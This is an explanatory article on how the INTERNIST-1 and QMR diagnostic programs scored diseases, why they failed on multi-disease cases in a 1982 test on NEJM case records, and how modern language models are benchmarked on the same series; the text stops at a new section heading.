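# Failures of INTERNIST-1 and QMR on multi-disease and atypical clinical cases

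## INTERNIST-1 and how it reached a diagnosis

INTERNIST-1 was a computer program for diagnosing diseases across all of internal medicine, the field that covers illnesses of the heart, lungs, liver, kidneys and other organs in adults. A team at the University of Pittsburgh began building it in the early 1970s. A physician typed in a patient's symptoms, signs and test results. The program prompted the physician for more information, then named one or more diseases. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), ran on personal computers and kept the same medical knowledge base, but worked as a set of tools for the physician.

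The Pittsburgh team tested the program on unusually hard cases from clinicopathological conferences (CPCs), published teaching exercises in which an expert makes a diagnosis before the pathologist reveals the answer. In a 1982 test on nineteen such cases, the program found 25 of 43 confirmed major diagnoses and missed 18. The team had already removed every case with a major diagnosis missing from the program's knowledge base, so the misses came from how the program described diseases and reasoned about them. Tracing these misses requires some knowledge of the method. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes most of it in enough detail to work through by hand.

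### The search for a single explanation

Jack Myers chaired the Department of Medicine at Pittsburgh from 1955 to 1970 and was nationally known for solving cases that had defeated other clinicians. In *The background of INTERNIST I and QMR*, Myers gave two reasons for turning to computers. Internal medicine had grown too large for one person to remember, and busy practitioners often failed to consider the right diagnosis, particularly an unusual one, even when they knew all the relevant facts. He worked with Harry Pople, a computer scientist interested in artificial intelligence. Myers talked through dozens of clinicopathological conference (CPC) cases, explaining what each piece of information meant to him at each small step, and Pople wrote programs to imitate his reasoning. Randolph Miller, a second-year medical student who could program, joined in March 1973. In *A History of the INTERNIST-1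 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, Miller (2010) says that he initially served partly as a translator between the other two.

*On the Mechanization of Abductive Logic* (Pople, 1973) described the causal reasoning behind the first version of the program. Abduction is reasoning backwards from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. In Pople's small example, a patient has chills and pain in the upper right abdomen. Under the stored rules, an inflammatory process can cause chills, and a process in an organ can cause pain where that organ lies. The rules also include the facts that an abscess is inflammatory and that the liver lies in the upper right abdomen. Working back from each symptom, the program finds that one hypothesis, a liver abscess, could explain both. Following Occam's razor, Pople ranked hypotheses higher the more observations they accounted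 for.

This approach works when one disease explains all the findings (symptoms, signs, items of history and test results). According to Miller, the running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. If the patient had two independent diseases, or a "red herring" that no disease explained, the search for a unifying explanation did not converge. Myers remembered a slow program, overloaded with anatomy and physiology, that got stuck in loops. The team abandoned it after about a year. Myers and Miller differ slightly on the date. Myers put the basic structure of the replacement in 1972, while Miller recalled that the others were just abandoning the first approach when he arrived the following spring.

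Pople (1982), in *Heuristic Methods for Imposing Structure on Ill-Structured Problems*, pointed out that most diagnostic programs of the period started from a fixed list of diseases and assumed that the patient had exactly one of them. This assumption is tolerable in a program for acute abdominal pain, for example, where the physician has already decided what kind of problem it is. It fails for internal medicine as a whole, because a patient can have heart disease and liver disease together. Even patients with one disease have findings that it does not explain, such as a misremembered history, the lasting effects of an old illness or a false-positive test. A program also cannot simply try every combination, because 500 diseases make 124,750 possible pairs and more than 20 million possible triples.

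At Myers's suggestion, the team moved to a more empirical scheme. The new program would match findings directly to diseases, mostly without modeling how the diseases caused them, and would work through a complicated case one problem at a time. It was first called DIALOG, for "diagnostic logic". By 1975 it covered about half of the major diseases of internal medicine (Pople, Myers and Miller, *DIALOG*, 1975). Another company already owned the name, so the program was renamed INTERNIST and later INTERNIST-1.

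### What the program knew

By 1982, after 15 person-years of work, the knowledge base held more than 500 disease profiles and about 3,550 findings. A disease profile lists the findings that physicians have reported in patients with that disease. The contributors, many of them medical students, wrote the profiles from the published literature. According to Miller, a typical disease took two to four weeks of full-time reading, and a finding went into a profile only if two separate groups had reported it in their own patients. Myers refused to adjust profiles just to improve the program's results on particular test cases. When the program missed a diagnosis, he looked for a gap in the profile and filled it only if the literature supported the change.

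Three weights express most of the medical judgement. Each finding in a disease profile has two of them. Evoking strength, from 0 to 5, is how strongly the finding should make a physician think of that disease. Frequency, from 1 to 5, is how often patients with the disease have the finding. The third weight, import, also runs from 1 to 5, but it is the same for a finding whatever the disease. It rates how much the finding needs to be explained in any patient. Myers gave a massively enlarged spleen as an example of import 5 and loss of appetite as an example of import 1.

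| Value | Evoking strength | Frequency | Import |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common a finding to suggest any disease | (not used) | (not used) |
| 1 | The disease is a rare cause of the finding | Rare in the disease | Usually unimportant, common in healthy people |
| 2 | Causes a substantial minority of instances | In a substantial minority of cases | Often ignorable, depending on context |
| 3 | The most common cause, but not overwhelmingly | In about half of cases | Medium importance, may be unreliable |
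| 4 | The overwhelming cause | In a substantial majority of cases | Can only rarely be disregarded |
| 5 | The finding proves the disease (it is "pathognomonic") | In essentially all cases | A final diagnosis must explain it |

Evoking strength rates how strongly a finding suggests a disease, while frequency rates how often patients with the disease have the finding. The two can differ widely for the same finding. Fever has a frequency of 4 in alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, because most of these patients are feverish. Its evoking strength for alcoholic hepatitis is 0 because so many other diseases cause fever.

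The weights look like probabilities, but the team did not calculate them as probabilities. Miller and colleagues called them shorthand for judgement, because the medical literature mostly lacked true quantitative information. Contributors could base the frequencies on published case series, but the evoking strengths came mainly from Myers and other senior clinicians and partly reflect how common each disease is. Heckerman and Miller, in *Towards a Better Understanding of the INTERNIST-1 Knowledge Base*, later examined two probabilistic readings of evoking strength, one based on its definition and the other on how the scoring used it.

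The knowledge base also contained about 2,600 links between diseases. Each link recorded that one disease caused another, predisposed to it, preceded it or tended to occur with it. Some of these "diseases" were bodily states, such as heart failure or fluid in the abdomen, which the team profiled because physicians treat them as starting points for diagnosis. The team also split up some illnesses that attack many organs. Myers explained that the long profiles of such illnesses matched so many findings that they had an unfair advantage. Lupus therefore had separate entries for its kidney and brain forms, so that each could compete with other diseases of the same organ, and links joined the forms back together. About 6,500 other entries related findings to each other, so that the program would not, for instance, ask about a man's menstrual periods.

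### From findings to scores

The user began a consultation by entering the patient's findings, both those present and those known to be absent, in the program's fixed vocabulary. For each finding that was present, the program retrieved (or "evoked") every disease the finding could suggest. When the findings so far did not distinguish between several related diseases, the program kept a single entry for their category, such as a type of liver disease, until it had to separate them.

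For each evoked disease, the program then kept four lists: findings present in the patient and explained by the disease, findings expected in the disease but absent, findings present but not explained, and findings in the disease's profile about which it had no information yet. A disease "explained" a finding only in the sense that the finding appeared in its profile.

The program computes the score from the first three lists. Explained findings add points according to their evoking strength. Expected but absent findings subtract points according to their frequency, and unexplained findings according to their import.

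| Weight | Points added: finding explained (evoking strength) | Points subtracted: finding expected but absent (frequency) | Points subtracted: finding present but unexplained (import) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 20 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 15 | 20 |
| 5 | 80 | 30 | 40 |

The upper parts of the scales roughly double at each step. Pople explained that this was deliberate, so that two findings of evoking strength 4 would count as much as one of strength 5, and two of strength 3 as much as one of strength 4.

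A hypothetical patient scored against the published profile of alcoholic hepatitis illustrates the calculation. The patient has jaundice (evoking strength 1, 4 points), a history of chronic alcoholism (strength 2, 10 points), a moderately raised level of the liver enzyme SGOT (strength 2, 10 points) and a fever (strength 0, 1 point). A liver biopsy shows Mallory bodies, which are clumps of protein inside the liver cells (strength 3, 20 points). These findings add up to 45 points. The patient has a normal appetite, and because loss of appetite has a frequency of 4 in this disease, its absence subtracts 15 points. The patient also has one finding of import 4 that is not in the profile, which subtracts another 20. The score is 45 − 15 − 20 = 10.

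Fever added only one point to that sum. If the user had entered it as absent, the program would have subtracted 15 points, because it uses one weight for findings that are present and another for findings that are absent. The absence of a common but unspecific symptom can therefore lower a disease's score much more than its presence would raise it.

Once the program had concluded a disease, any disease linked to it got a bonus of 20 points times the frequency on the link. For example, alcoholic hepatitis has a link of frequency 2 to hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, and a link of frequency 3 to a form of cirrhosis. After the program concluded alcoholic hepatitis, encephalopathy would start with 40 extra points and the cirrhosis with 60. A finding of evoking strength 4 is also worth 40 points, so links could strongly affect the second and later diagnoses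 in a case, though they had no effect on the first.

### Which diseases compete

The program sorted the diseases by score and temporarily set aside any that fell too far below the top score. Some of the remaining diseases were competing explanations of the same findings, but others might explain a different part of the patient's illness, and comparing those with the top-scoring disease would be a mistake. Myers described the aim as comparing apples with apples, so that a heart disease would be compared with other heart diseases and not with a brain disease the patient might also have.

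INTERNIST-1 grouped diseases afresh for each patient, using only the findings. The team had built a hierarchy of diseases by medical category, but it was too rigid because each disease could appear in only one place. Infectious mononucleosis is an infection of both the liver cells and the lymph nodes. Alcoholic hepatitis can look like a blockage of bile flow in one patient and massive death of liver cells in another.

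The rule is short. Take the observed findings that disease A leaves unexplained, and those that disease B leaves unexplained. A and B are competitors if one of these sets is a subset of the other. Otherwise they are not competitors, and the patient may have both. Writing U(A) for the findings that A leaves unexplained:

A and B compete if U(A) ⊆ U(B) or U(B) ⊆ U(A).

Put another way, two diseases compete when together they explain no more than one of them explains alone. Take a patient with jaundice, dark urine, fever, cough and chest pain, and three diseases with profiles simplified for the purpose:

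| Disease | Explains | Leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Viral hepatitis (highest score) | Jaundice, dark urine, fever | Cough, chest pain |
| Bile-duct stone | Jaundice, dark urine | Fever, cough, chest pain |
| Pneumonia | Fever, cough, chest pain | Jaundice, dark urine |

Hepatitis and the stone compete because the stone explains none of the findings that hepatitis leaves unexplained. Pneumonia explains the cough and chest pain that hepatitis cannot, and hepatitis explains the jaundice and dark urine that pneumonia cannot. Neither disease's set of unexplained findings contains the other's, so they do not compete. The program would group hepatitis and the stone as competing diagnoses and leave pneumonia for later.

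The leading disease and its competitors make up a problem area, and the program assumes that the patient has exactly one of them. It can therefore diagnose by exclusion, concluding that the patient has the last remaining disease once it has ruled out the others, even without a finding that proves it.

Miller and colleagues called the rule "remarkably powerful yet simple". Findings that do not fit the leading disease no longer block the search, as they did in the first version. But the rule is sensitive to small differences between disease profiles. If the profile for a bile-duct stone also included chest pain, the stone would leave fever and cough unexplained, while hepatitis would leave cough and chest pain unexplained. Because neither set contains the other, the stone would drop out of the problem area and leave hepatitis without competitors. The program would then conclude hepatitis immediately,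 without asking any questions, although clinicians would still regard the two diseases as rival explanations of the jaundice. Miller and colleagues acknowledged that the program's groupings would not always resemble those of a physician.

### Questions, conclusions and deferrals

When the problem area contained two or more diseases, the program accepted the highest-scoring disease as a diagnosis if it led the runner-up by at least 90 points. This threshold was based on the scoring scale and is slightly more than the 80 points given for a pathognomonic finding.

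When the gap was smaller, the program asked questions in one of three modes. If the runner-up was 46 to 89 points behind, it used "pursuing" mode and asked about findings with a high evoking strength for the leader, which could extend the lead enough to conclude the diagnosis. If the leader had two to four contenders within 45 points, it used "discriminating" mode and asked questions likely to separate their scores. With five or more, it used "ruling out" mode and asked about findings that are nearly always present in the contenders, so that a few negative answers would eliminate some of them.

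The program asked questions in small groups, starting with the patient's history, then the physical examination, then laboratory tests, in order of cost and danger. After each group it rescored everything and rebuilt the problem area from the new leader. Its focus could therefore jump to a different part of the illness if a line of questions was unproductive. Pople reported that in complex cases the program often began with a wholly inappropriate problem and spent a long time on it, though he thought this rarely led to a false conclusion.

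Only the lead matters, not the absolute score. The alcoholic hepatitis above, with 10 points, would win if its nearest competitor stood at −80. Some outside evidence supports this design. Howard Sherman, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rebuilt the method for his thesis, *A Comparative Study of Computer-Aided Clinical Diagnosis of Birth Defects* (1981), alongside a version of the Present Illness Program, a rival system that concluded a disease when its score passed a fixed threshold. Both used the same database of birth defects. According to the results Pople quotes from the thesis, the INTERNIST method concluded the correct syndrome in 34 of 35 cases and concluded nothing in the other. The rival was correct in 30, and it concluded a wrong syndrome in two cases where another hypothesis had a very close score. The differences were not statistically significant, and birth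 defects are a far smaller field than internal medicine. Still, requiring a lead should prevent errors like those two, provided the right disease is among the competitors.

Sometimes the program ran out of useful questions before any disease had a 90-point lead. If it was pursuing a single leading disease at that point, it relaxed the requirement and diagnosed that disease. If several diseases still had similar scores, it displayed the ranked list with a message that it could not choose among them, deferred the problem, and moved on to other findings. Pople hoped that solving another problem in the same patient would help with the deferred one, and wrote that it often did.

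After concluding that a disease was present, the program removed every finding that the disease explained, added the link bonuses, and started again with the remaining findings. This allowed it to reach a second and third diagnosis. In the example above, once the program had concluded hepatitis and removed the jaundice, dark urine and fever, it would have to evaluate pneumonia on the cough and chest pain alone, although fever is also a symptom of pneumonia. The program could not retract a conclusion, even when later answers contradicted it. The cycle ended when every remaining finding had an import of 2 or less. A full session, including translating the case into the program's vocabulary, typically took a clinician 60 to 90 minutes.

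### Case 30-1969

Miller and colleagues printed the transcript of one consultation, on a case that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published in 1969. The patient was a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver, fluid in the abdomen, a flapping tremor of the hands, stiff joints and sharp chest pain when she breathed. The user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent, including chronic alcoholism and fever.

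The program ranked chronic active hepatitis, a persistent inflammation of the liver, first. It listed 24 findings as explained by this disease and set aside 15 others, including the tremor, the chest pain and raised blood ammonia. The only serious competitor in the problem area was primary biliary cirrhosis, which destroys the small bile ducts. With two contenders, the program entered discriminating mode. It asked about cholesterol, which tends to be high in biliary cirrhosis, but the published case did not give it. The user answered no to questions about fatty deposits in the skin and target-shaped red blood cells. The program also asked two questions about urea in the blood, only because poor kidney function would have made a later urine test unreliable. It then concluded chronic active hepatitis. In their commentary on the transcript, Miller and colleagues judged that the program had probably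 been close to this conclusion before it asked anything.

After removing the findings explained by hepatitis, the program turned to the swollen abdomen, the recent weight gain and the analysis of the abdominal fluid. Chronic active hepatitis can cause fluid to collect in the abdomen, and this link added a bonus to the score for transudative ascites, a collection of watery, low-protein fluid. The program concluded that diagnosis. The remaining findings were the tremor, the ammonia, a fast pulse and a raised pulse pressure. Another link from hepatitis raised the score of hepatic encephalopathy, and the program began to pursue it. The only useful test left was on the spinal fluid, but nobody had done a lumbar puncture, so the program relaxed its requirement and concluded encephalopathy without the full 90-point lead.

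The method suits this patient well. Her liver disease caused her other two conditions, and the knowledge base contains both links. The liver disease also has by far the most supporting findings, so the program diagnosed it first. Each correct diagnosis then removed the findings it explained and, through the links, led the program to the next. Miller and colleagues stopped the run at that point, with the arthritis and the pleurisy still unexplained.

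## The 1982 test on nineteen published hospital cases

Case 30-1969 suited INTERNIST-1 well, so it is weak evidence of how often the program was right. To estimate its accuracy, Miller and colleagues ran the program on nineteen cases from the same journal and the same year. They compared its diagnoses with those of the doctors who treated the patients and the experts who discussed the cases in print.

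### The cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has published clinicopathological conferences since 1923, when the physician Richard Cabot started the series. In *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (2025), Buckley, Conci and colleagues describe the format. Each case comes from a live conference at the Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. An expert, called the discussant, works in front of colleagues from a prepared account of a real patient, and has usually had no part in the patient's care. By the late 1950s, physicians and computing pioneers were studying these cases to work out the logic of diagnosis, and hoped to build computers that could solve them.

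Miller and colleagues said they used CPCs because the cases were difficult and the published accounts had enough detail for a computer analysis. The format also supplied a confirmed answer and two sets of human diagnoses to compare with the program's.

The team chose CPCs from 1969 because it had used none from that year during development, so they could not have prompted earlier corrections to the disease profiles. It had run hundreds of other cases through the program to find faults in the knowledge base and the code, and many of these were CPCs from the same journal. The team reviewed Cases 1-1969 to 42-1969 and kept the nineteen whose major diagnoses were all in the knowledge base, dropping the other 23 before the test began.

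### How the team scored the diagnoses

For each case, the team entered only the findings that the journal had printed before the pathologist's report, so the program had the same facts as the discussant. The team did not change the knowledge base during the test.

The results cover only major diagnoses, which were the diseases central to the patient's problem. They exclude minor diagnoses, which were diseases that mattered less, including those that the published account described only in part and those that doctors had already treated successfully. An answer was correct if the pathologists had confirmed the disease, or if everyone agreed that the patient had the syndrome.

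Both the program and the physicians could get credit for a *definitive* or a *tentative* diagnosis. A definitive diagnosis stated that the patient had the correct disease, while a tentative one was an unresolved list with the correct disease at the top. A list with the correct disease in second place received no credit. The two categories matched the ways INTERNIST-1 could finish with a problem area, by concluding a disease or by deferring the choice.

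Miller and colleagues kept separate counts of the diseases the program missed and the diseases it wrongly diagnosed. A single misjudgement could add to both counts, as in Case 23-1969, where the program concluded that a patient with pancreatitis had liver cancer.

### The results

The nineteen patients had 43 major diagnoses between them, or about 2.3 each.

| | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Case discussants |
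|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, definitive | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, tentative | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Share of the 43 found | 58% | 65% | 81% |
| Wrong disease named, definitive | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Wrong disease named, tentative | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| Wrong diseases named, total | 11 | 13 | 13 |

The program found three fewer diagnoses than the hospital's own doctors and ten fewer than the discussants. The gap between the program and the hospital doctors is small partly because tentative answers received full credit. If only definitive answers are counted, the program found 40% of the 43 diagnoses, the hospital doctors 53% and the discussants 67%.

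The program also named the fewest wrong diseases. The discussants made more than twice as many wrong definitive diagnoses, but they also made far more definitive diagnoses overall, 40 to the program's 22. In four of the five instances where the program made a wrong definitive diagnosis, the discussant had made a wrong diagnosis too.

In seven instances INTERNIST-1 made a correct diagnosis that the hospital clinicians or the discussant had failed to make. This is the best evidence in the test that the program could have been useful to a physician. But "or" matters here, because in some of these instances one of the two had found the disease. Miller and colleagues also reported that of the program's own 18 misses, the clinicians, the discussant or both had missed 11. Together these figures give the overlap between the program and the physicians:

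| | INTERNIST-1 found it | INTERNIST-1 missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians and discussant both found it | 18 | 7 | 25 |
| One or both of them missed it | 7 | 11 | 18 |

The clinicians missed 15 diagnoses and the discussants missed 8, a total of 23. Since only 18 different diagnoses were involved, both groups must have missed the same five. A physician had therefore correctly diagnosed the disease in at least two of the program's seven successes.

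The table also shows that the program mostly had trouble where physicians did. It found 72% of the diagnoses that both sets of physicians made, and 39% of the rest. The seven diagnoses that both sets of physicians made but the program missed are probably the most informative failures, because the published facts were enough for a person to find these diseases and the knowledge base contained all seven.

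### What went wrong

Miller and colleagues traced the program's errors to eight causes. They put four down to the knowledge base and four to the computer program.

| Cause | What it involved |
|---|---|
| **Knowledge base** | |
| Missing content | A finding left out of a disease profile, or no term in the vocabulary for an important finding |
| Incorrect content | A wrong evoking strength, frequency or import |
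| No anatomical knowledge | Findings that did not specify well enough which part of the body was affected |
| No degrees of severity | No way to record how severe some findings, or the damage to an organ, were |
| **Computer program** | |
| No reasoning about time | No use of the order in which findings appeared |
| Failure of the scoring | Points that favored the wrong disease |
| No overview | Work on one problem area at a time, with no view of the whole illness |
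| Wrong attribution | A finding credited to a disease that had not caused it |

Wrong attribution was the most frequent failure, with six instances. It happens because INTERNIST-1 removes explained findings after each conclusion, which can take away evidence for a second disease. Two other failures came from poor recognition of severity, one in a case of low blood potassium and the other in a case of vasculitis (inflammation of the blood vessels) that had spread through the body.

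The scoring could go wrong because it treated related findings as separate evidence. The liver normally clears bilirubin, a yellow pigment, from the blood. When bilirubin builds up, the skin turns yellow, the urine darkens and a urine test detects the pigment. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, these three findings have evoking strengths of 1, 1 and 2, which add 4, 4 and 10 points, so the disease gets 18 points from one disturbance. According to Miller and colleagues, this double counting unfairly favored the most common explanation for a set of findings. This is a particular handicap in CPCs, where the answer is often an uncommon disease.

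Some causes are also harder to remove than others. Someone can correct a missing finding or a wrong weight by editing the disease profile. Such edits could not make the program reason about time, because the vocabulary and the profiles had no place to record when things happened. It is hard to assign this fault to either the knowledge base or the program. Miller and colleagues classed the lack of temporal reasoning as a program fault, but elsewhere in the paper they attributed it to the form of the disease profiles.

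### The verdict

Miller and colleagues judged the program "qualitatively similar" to the hospital clinicians and inferior to the discussants. They concluded that it was "not sufficiently reliable for clinical applications" and should remain a research tool.

The kinds of error the program made support such a firm verdict better than the counts alone, which do not obviously justify it because the hospital's doctors missed nearly as many diagnoses. The program could not reason about anatomy or time, could not consider several problem areas together, and sometimes attributed findings to the wrong disease. It also could not explain its reasoning, which would have made such mistakes harder for a physician to catch.

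Miller and colleagues were nonetheless impressed that such simple methods had done so well. They had never meant the test to validate the program for clinical use, and wrote that nobody should use CPCs for that purpose. They wanted a prospective trial, with new patients, to compare the refined program with clinicians on accuracy, cost-effectiveness and danger to the patient.

In 2010, Miller summarized the shortcomings exposed by the test as problems with severity, timing and anatomy. He left out wrong attribution, the most frequent error reported in the 1982 paper.

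### How much the test can show

Nineteen cases are too few to tell whether the program and the hospital doctors differed in accuracy. The program got 58% of the 43 diagnoses right, with a rough 95% confidence interval of about 43% to 72%, and the doctors got 65%, with an interval of about 50% to 78%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the diagnoses as independent when they came from only nineteen patients. The evidence that the discussants did better than the program is stronger, because they got ten more diagnoses right.

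The developers themselves selected the cases, decided which diagnoses were major, translated each account into the program's vocabulary and judged the answers. Members of the project had read the final diagnoses before anyone entered a case, because they needed them to choose the nineteen cases. The paper does not report that whoever translated the cases was unaware of the diagnoses.

Entering a case could require many judgements. The user entered 65 findings for Case 30-1969, and had to decide whether to include each one and which standard term fitted the published text. A person who knows the diagnosis can unintentionally choose terms that favour it. Classifying diagnoses as major or minor also left room for judgement, since a disease that the account described only in part could count as minor. There is no sign that the team abused this freedom, and it published an unflattering result,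 but an independent group might have obtained a different score.

Stopping runs early could also have lowered the count of wrong diagnoses. If the team had not cut short the printed run of Case 30-1969, the program might have named a wrong disease for the arthritis or the pleurisy. The figure of 11 wrong diagnoses is too low if the team stopped the other runs in the same way, which the paper leaves open.

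It is hard to say whether the program would have done better or worse in a clinic than it did on CPCs. The diseases in CPCs are unusually difficult, which would lower its score. But someone has already examined the patient, ordered the tests and written up the relevant results, which spares the program much of the work of diagnosis. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) states that performance on CPCs "in no way reflects a broader measure of competence in a physician's duties."

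The comparison with physicians may also be uneven because the physicians made their diagnoses in or before 1969, while the printed run of Case 30-1969 is dated 15 May 1981. The program's knowledge base therefore probably drew on about twelve more years of medical literature. This advantage is an inference from the dates, and Miller and colleagues do not discuss it.

The size of this advantage is uncertain. Miller later estimated that the known findings of a typical disease change by 1% to 3% a year. At that rate, roughly 11% to 31% of a profile would have changed between 1969 and 1981. But much of the change in medical knowledge concerns new kinds of tests, whose results could not appear in the 1969 cases, so the advantage was probably smaller than those percentages suggest.

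### The same series as a test for language models

Researchers now use the same series to test large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and need no hand-built disease profiles. CPC-Bench, from a 2025 paper by Buckley and colleagues, uses 7,102 CPCs published between 1923 and 2025. Its ten tasks include naming diagnoses, choosing the next test and interpreting images.

For the main diagnostic task, a model reads the case presentation and lists up to ten possible diagnoses. A second language model checks whether the final diagnosis is on the list and where it ranks. On 377 cases from 2015 to 2025, OpenAI's o3 model put the final diagnosis first in 60% and in its top ten in 84%. In an earlier study of 302 CPCs, twenty internal medicine physicians with unrestricted access to electronic search reached 24% and 45% on the same measures.

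*Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), the same team's revision of the paper, centers on Dr. CaBot, a system that searches the medical literature and writes a full discussion in the style of a human discussant. Five physicians compared its discussions with the published ones without knowing which was which. They failed to identify the source in 46 of 62 trials, and on average rated CaBot's versions higher. Such a discussion explains the reasons for a diagnosis, which INTERNIST-1 could not do.

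A 2026 study in *Science* tested another OpenAI model, o1, on 143 CPCs. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, the model listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%.

Other researchers make the model gather the facts itself, as INTERNIST-1 did in part. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 CPCs into step-by-step encounters. The model or physician starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one final diagnosis. A separate language model has the case file and answers each request.

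When a published case lacked a result, the system used by Nori and colleagues at first replied "Not Available". Those replies revealed which lines of inquiry were off track, so Nori and colleagues had the system invent a plausible result instead. INTERNIST-1 received no invented results for the cholesterol and spinal fluid tests missing from Case 30-1969.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the newest score on this benchmark, from a paper published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has a language model play a panel of physicians. It reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the 304 cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On a separate set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. All of these tests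 were simulations, and Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

Some of the old problems with CPCs remain. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark built on 300 of these cases, warns against reading its results as performance in routine practice, because the series favors unusual and difficult cases. The concern about dates has also become more serious. INTERNIST-1 may have benefited from medical knowledge newer than its test cases, but a language model may have been trained on the cases themselves, including their answers. Buckley and colleagues found similar performance on newer cases that were unlikely to have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues kept their 56 most recent cases apart for the same reason.

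The modern tests are more demanding than the 1982 test in one way, because Nori and colleagues took 304 consecutive cases without removing those with diseases that a model might not know. But they are also easier, because they do not score every disease the patient has. CPC-Bench scores only one final diagnosis, taken from the last section of the published case whose heading contains "diagnosis". Nori and colleagues' benchmark also accepts a single answer and grades it from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as correct. An answer that omits a secondary component can still get a 4 if the patient's treatment would stay largely the same. One that adds an unrelated disease to the correct diagnosis gets a 3 and fails.

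The 83% for MAI-DxO and the 58% for INTERNIST-1 measure different things. A model that named chronic active hepatitis in Case 30-1969 but missed the abdominal fluid and the encephalopathy could well pass a modern test, whereas the 1982 test would have given it credit only for the hepatitis.

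## The low-potassium case: several diseases in one patient

In the 1982 test, INTERNIST-1's most common error was attributing a finding to a disease that had not caused it. Miller and colleagues illustrated this with Case 17-1969. The program concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy, the brain disturbance that liver failure can cause, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. In fact, low potassium helps bring on encephalopathy, so something else must have lowered the potassium. The program should have searched for that cause but did not, because its rules treated the low potassium as already explained.

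Miller and colleagues do not report what lowered the patient's potassium, or whether the program missed a major diagnosis as a result. But the error follows from how the program stored and used its knowledge, and the same mechanism could hide a second disease in many other patients.

### A cause listed among the effects

A disease profile mixed findings that the disease causes with circumstances that make it more likely. The published profile of alcoholic hepatitis, for example, lists the patient's age, sex and drinking history alongside jaundice and fever. The program counted any finding in the profile as explained by the disease, even though hepatitis does not cause a patient's sex or drinking. In the printed run of Case 30-1969, the 24 findings it counted as explained by chronic active hepatitis include being female and being over 55.

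This is harmless for age and sex, which need no explanation. Low potassium does need one, and the contributors had no good way to enter it. An evoking strength would mark encephalopathy as a possible explanation of low potassium, which it is not. Leaving potassium out of the profile would have lost a useful clue, and the program would have counted low potassium against encephalopathy as an unexplained finding. Including it kept the clue but let the program treat the low potassium as explained by encephalopathy.

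After concluding a disease, the program also set aside any later findings listed in that disease's profile. A potassium result that came back after the program had concluded encephalopathy would therefore have helped no more than one entered at the start.

A better program would have counted low potassium as evidence for encephalopathy and still kept it on the list of findings to explain. Miller and colleagues wanted to separate predisposing factors from effects in a rebuilt knowledge base.

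### Diseases that share findings

Removing explained findings causes trouble even when every finding in a profile is a genuine effect of the disease. Take a patient with five findings, numbered 1 to 5, and three diseases:

| Disease | Explains | Leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 |
| B | 3, 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| C | 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |

The patient has all three diseases. Suppose each finding has an import of 3 and an evoking strength of 2 for every disease that lists it. A finding then adds 10 points to a disease that explains it and subtracts 10 from one that does not. A scores 40 − 10 = 30, while B and C each score 20 − 30 = −10.

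A ranks first, so the program builds the problem area around it. B explains nothing that A does not, so the program treats the two as competitors, only one of which the patient can have. C explains finding 5, which A cannot, so the program leaves C for later.

If the program then concludes A, it removes findings 1 to 4. No remaining finding suggests B, so the program will not ask about it again. C loses finding 4, leaving only finding 5 to support it. If finding 5 has an import of 2 or less, the program stops there and misses C as well.

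Even if finding 5 is important enough to keep the program going, C can now rank below a disease the patient does not have. Suppose such a disease, D, explains only finding 5, with an evoking strength of 3. At the start, D scores 20 − 40 = −20, 10 points behind C. After the program concludes A, only finding 5 counts, so D has 20 points and C has 10. D is now ahead, although there is no new information about the patient. A link from A to C in the knowledge base would add at least 20 points to C and put it back ahead, but this helps only if the two diseases are related.

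The outcome also depends on which disease the program concludes first:

| Concluded first | Findings left | What the program can still find |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | C, on finding 5 alone |
| B | 1, 2, 5 | A on findings 1 and 2, and C on finding 5 |
| C | 1, 2, 3 | A or B, but probably not both |

The program could find all three diseases only by starting with B. But it starts with the highest-scoring disease, which is often the one that explains the most findings, and concluding that disease also removes the most evidence for the others.

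The program could still diagnose B, because it rebuilds the problem area after each group of questions. If an answer reveals a sixth finding that B explains and A does not, the two diseases stop competing, and the program can diagnose B later. It misses B only if it concludes A before it learns of any such finding.

*Abductive reasoning in multiple fault diagnosis* (Finin and Morris, 1989) illustrates the same weakness with a car that stalls when warm. A fuel-system fault usually causes this, but in rare cases an electrical fault does. A program that deals with the electrical system first may attribute the stalling to an electrical fault, and so lose a valuable clue to a second fault, in the fuel system.

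They compare INTERNIST-1 with methods that consider whole sets of faults together. One of these, set covering, looks for a small set of diseases that jointly explain every finding. For the patient above, the answer is A and C. Set covering never removes finding 4, so C keeps both of its findings and stays in the answer however unimportant finding 5 may be. But set covering also leaves out B, because A and C already explain everything. INTERNIST-1 can miss C because of the order in which it works, but it misses B because it favors the simplest explanation, as many other diagnostic methods do. A physician with only these five findings might well miss B too.

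### Credit without a check

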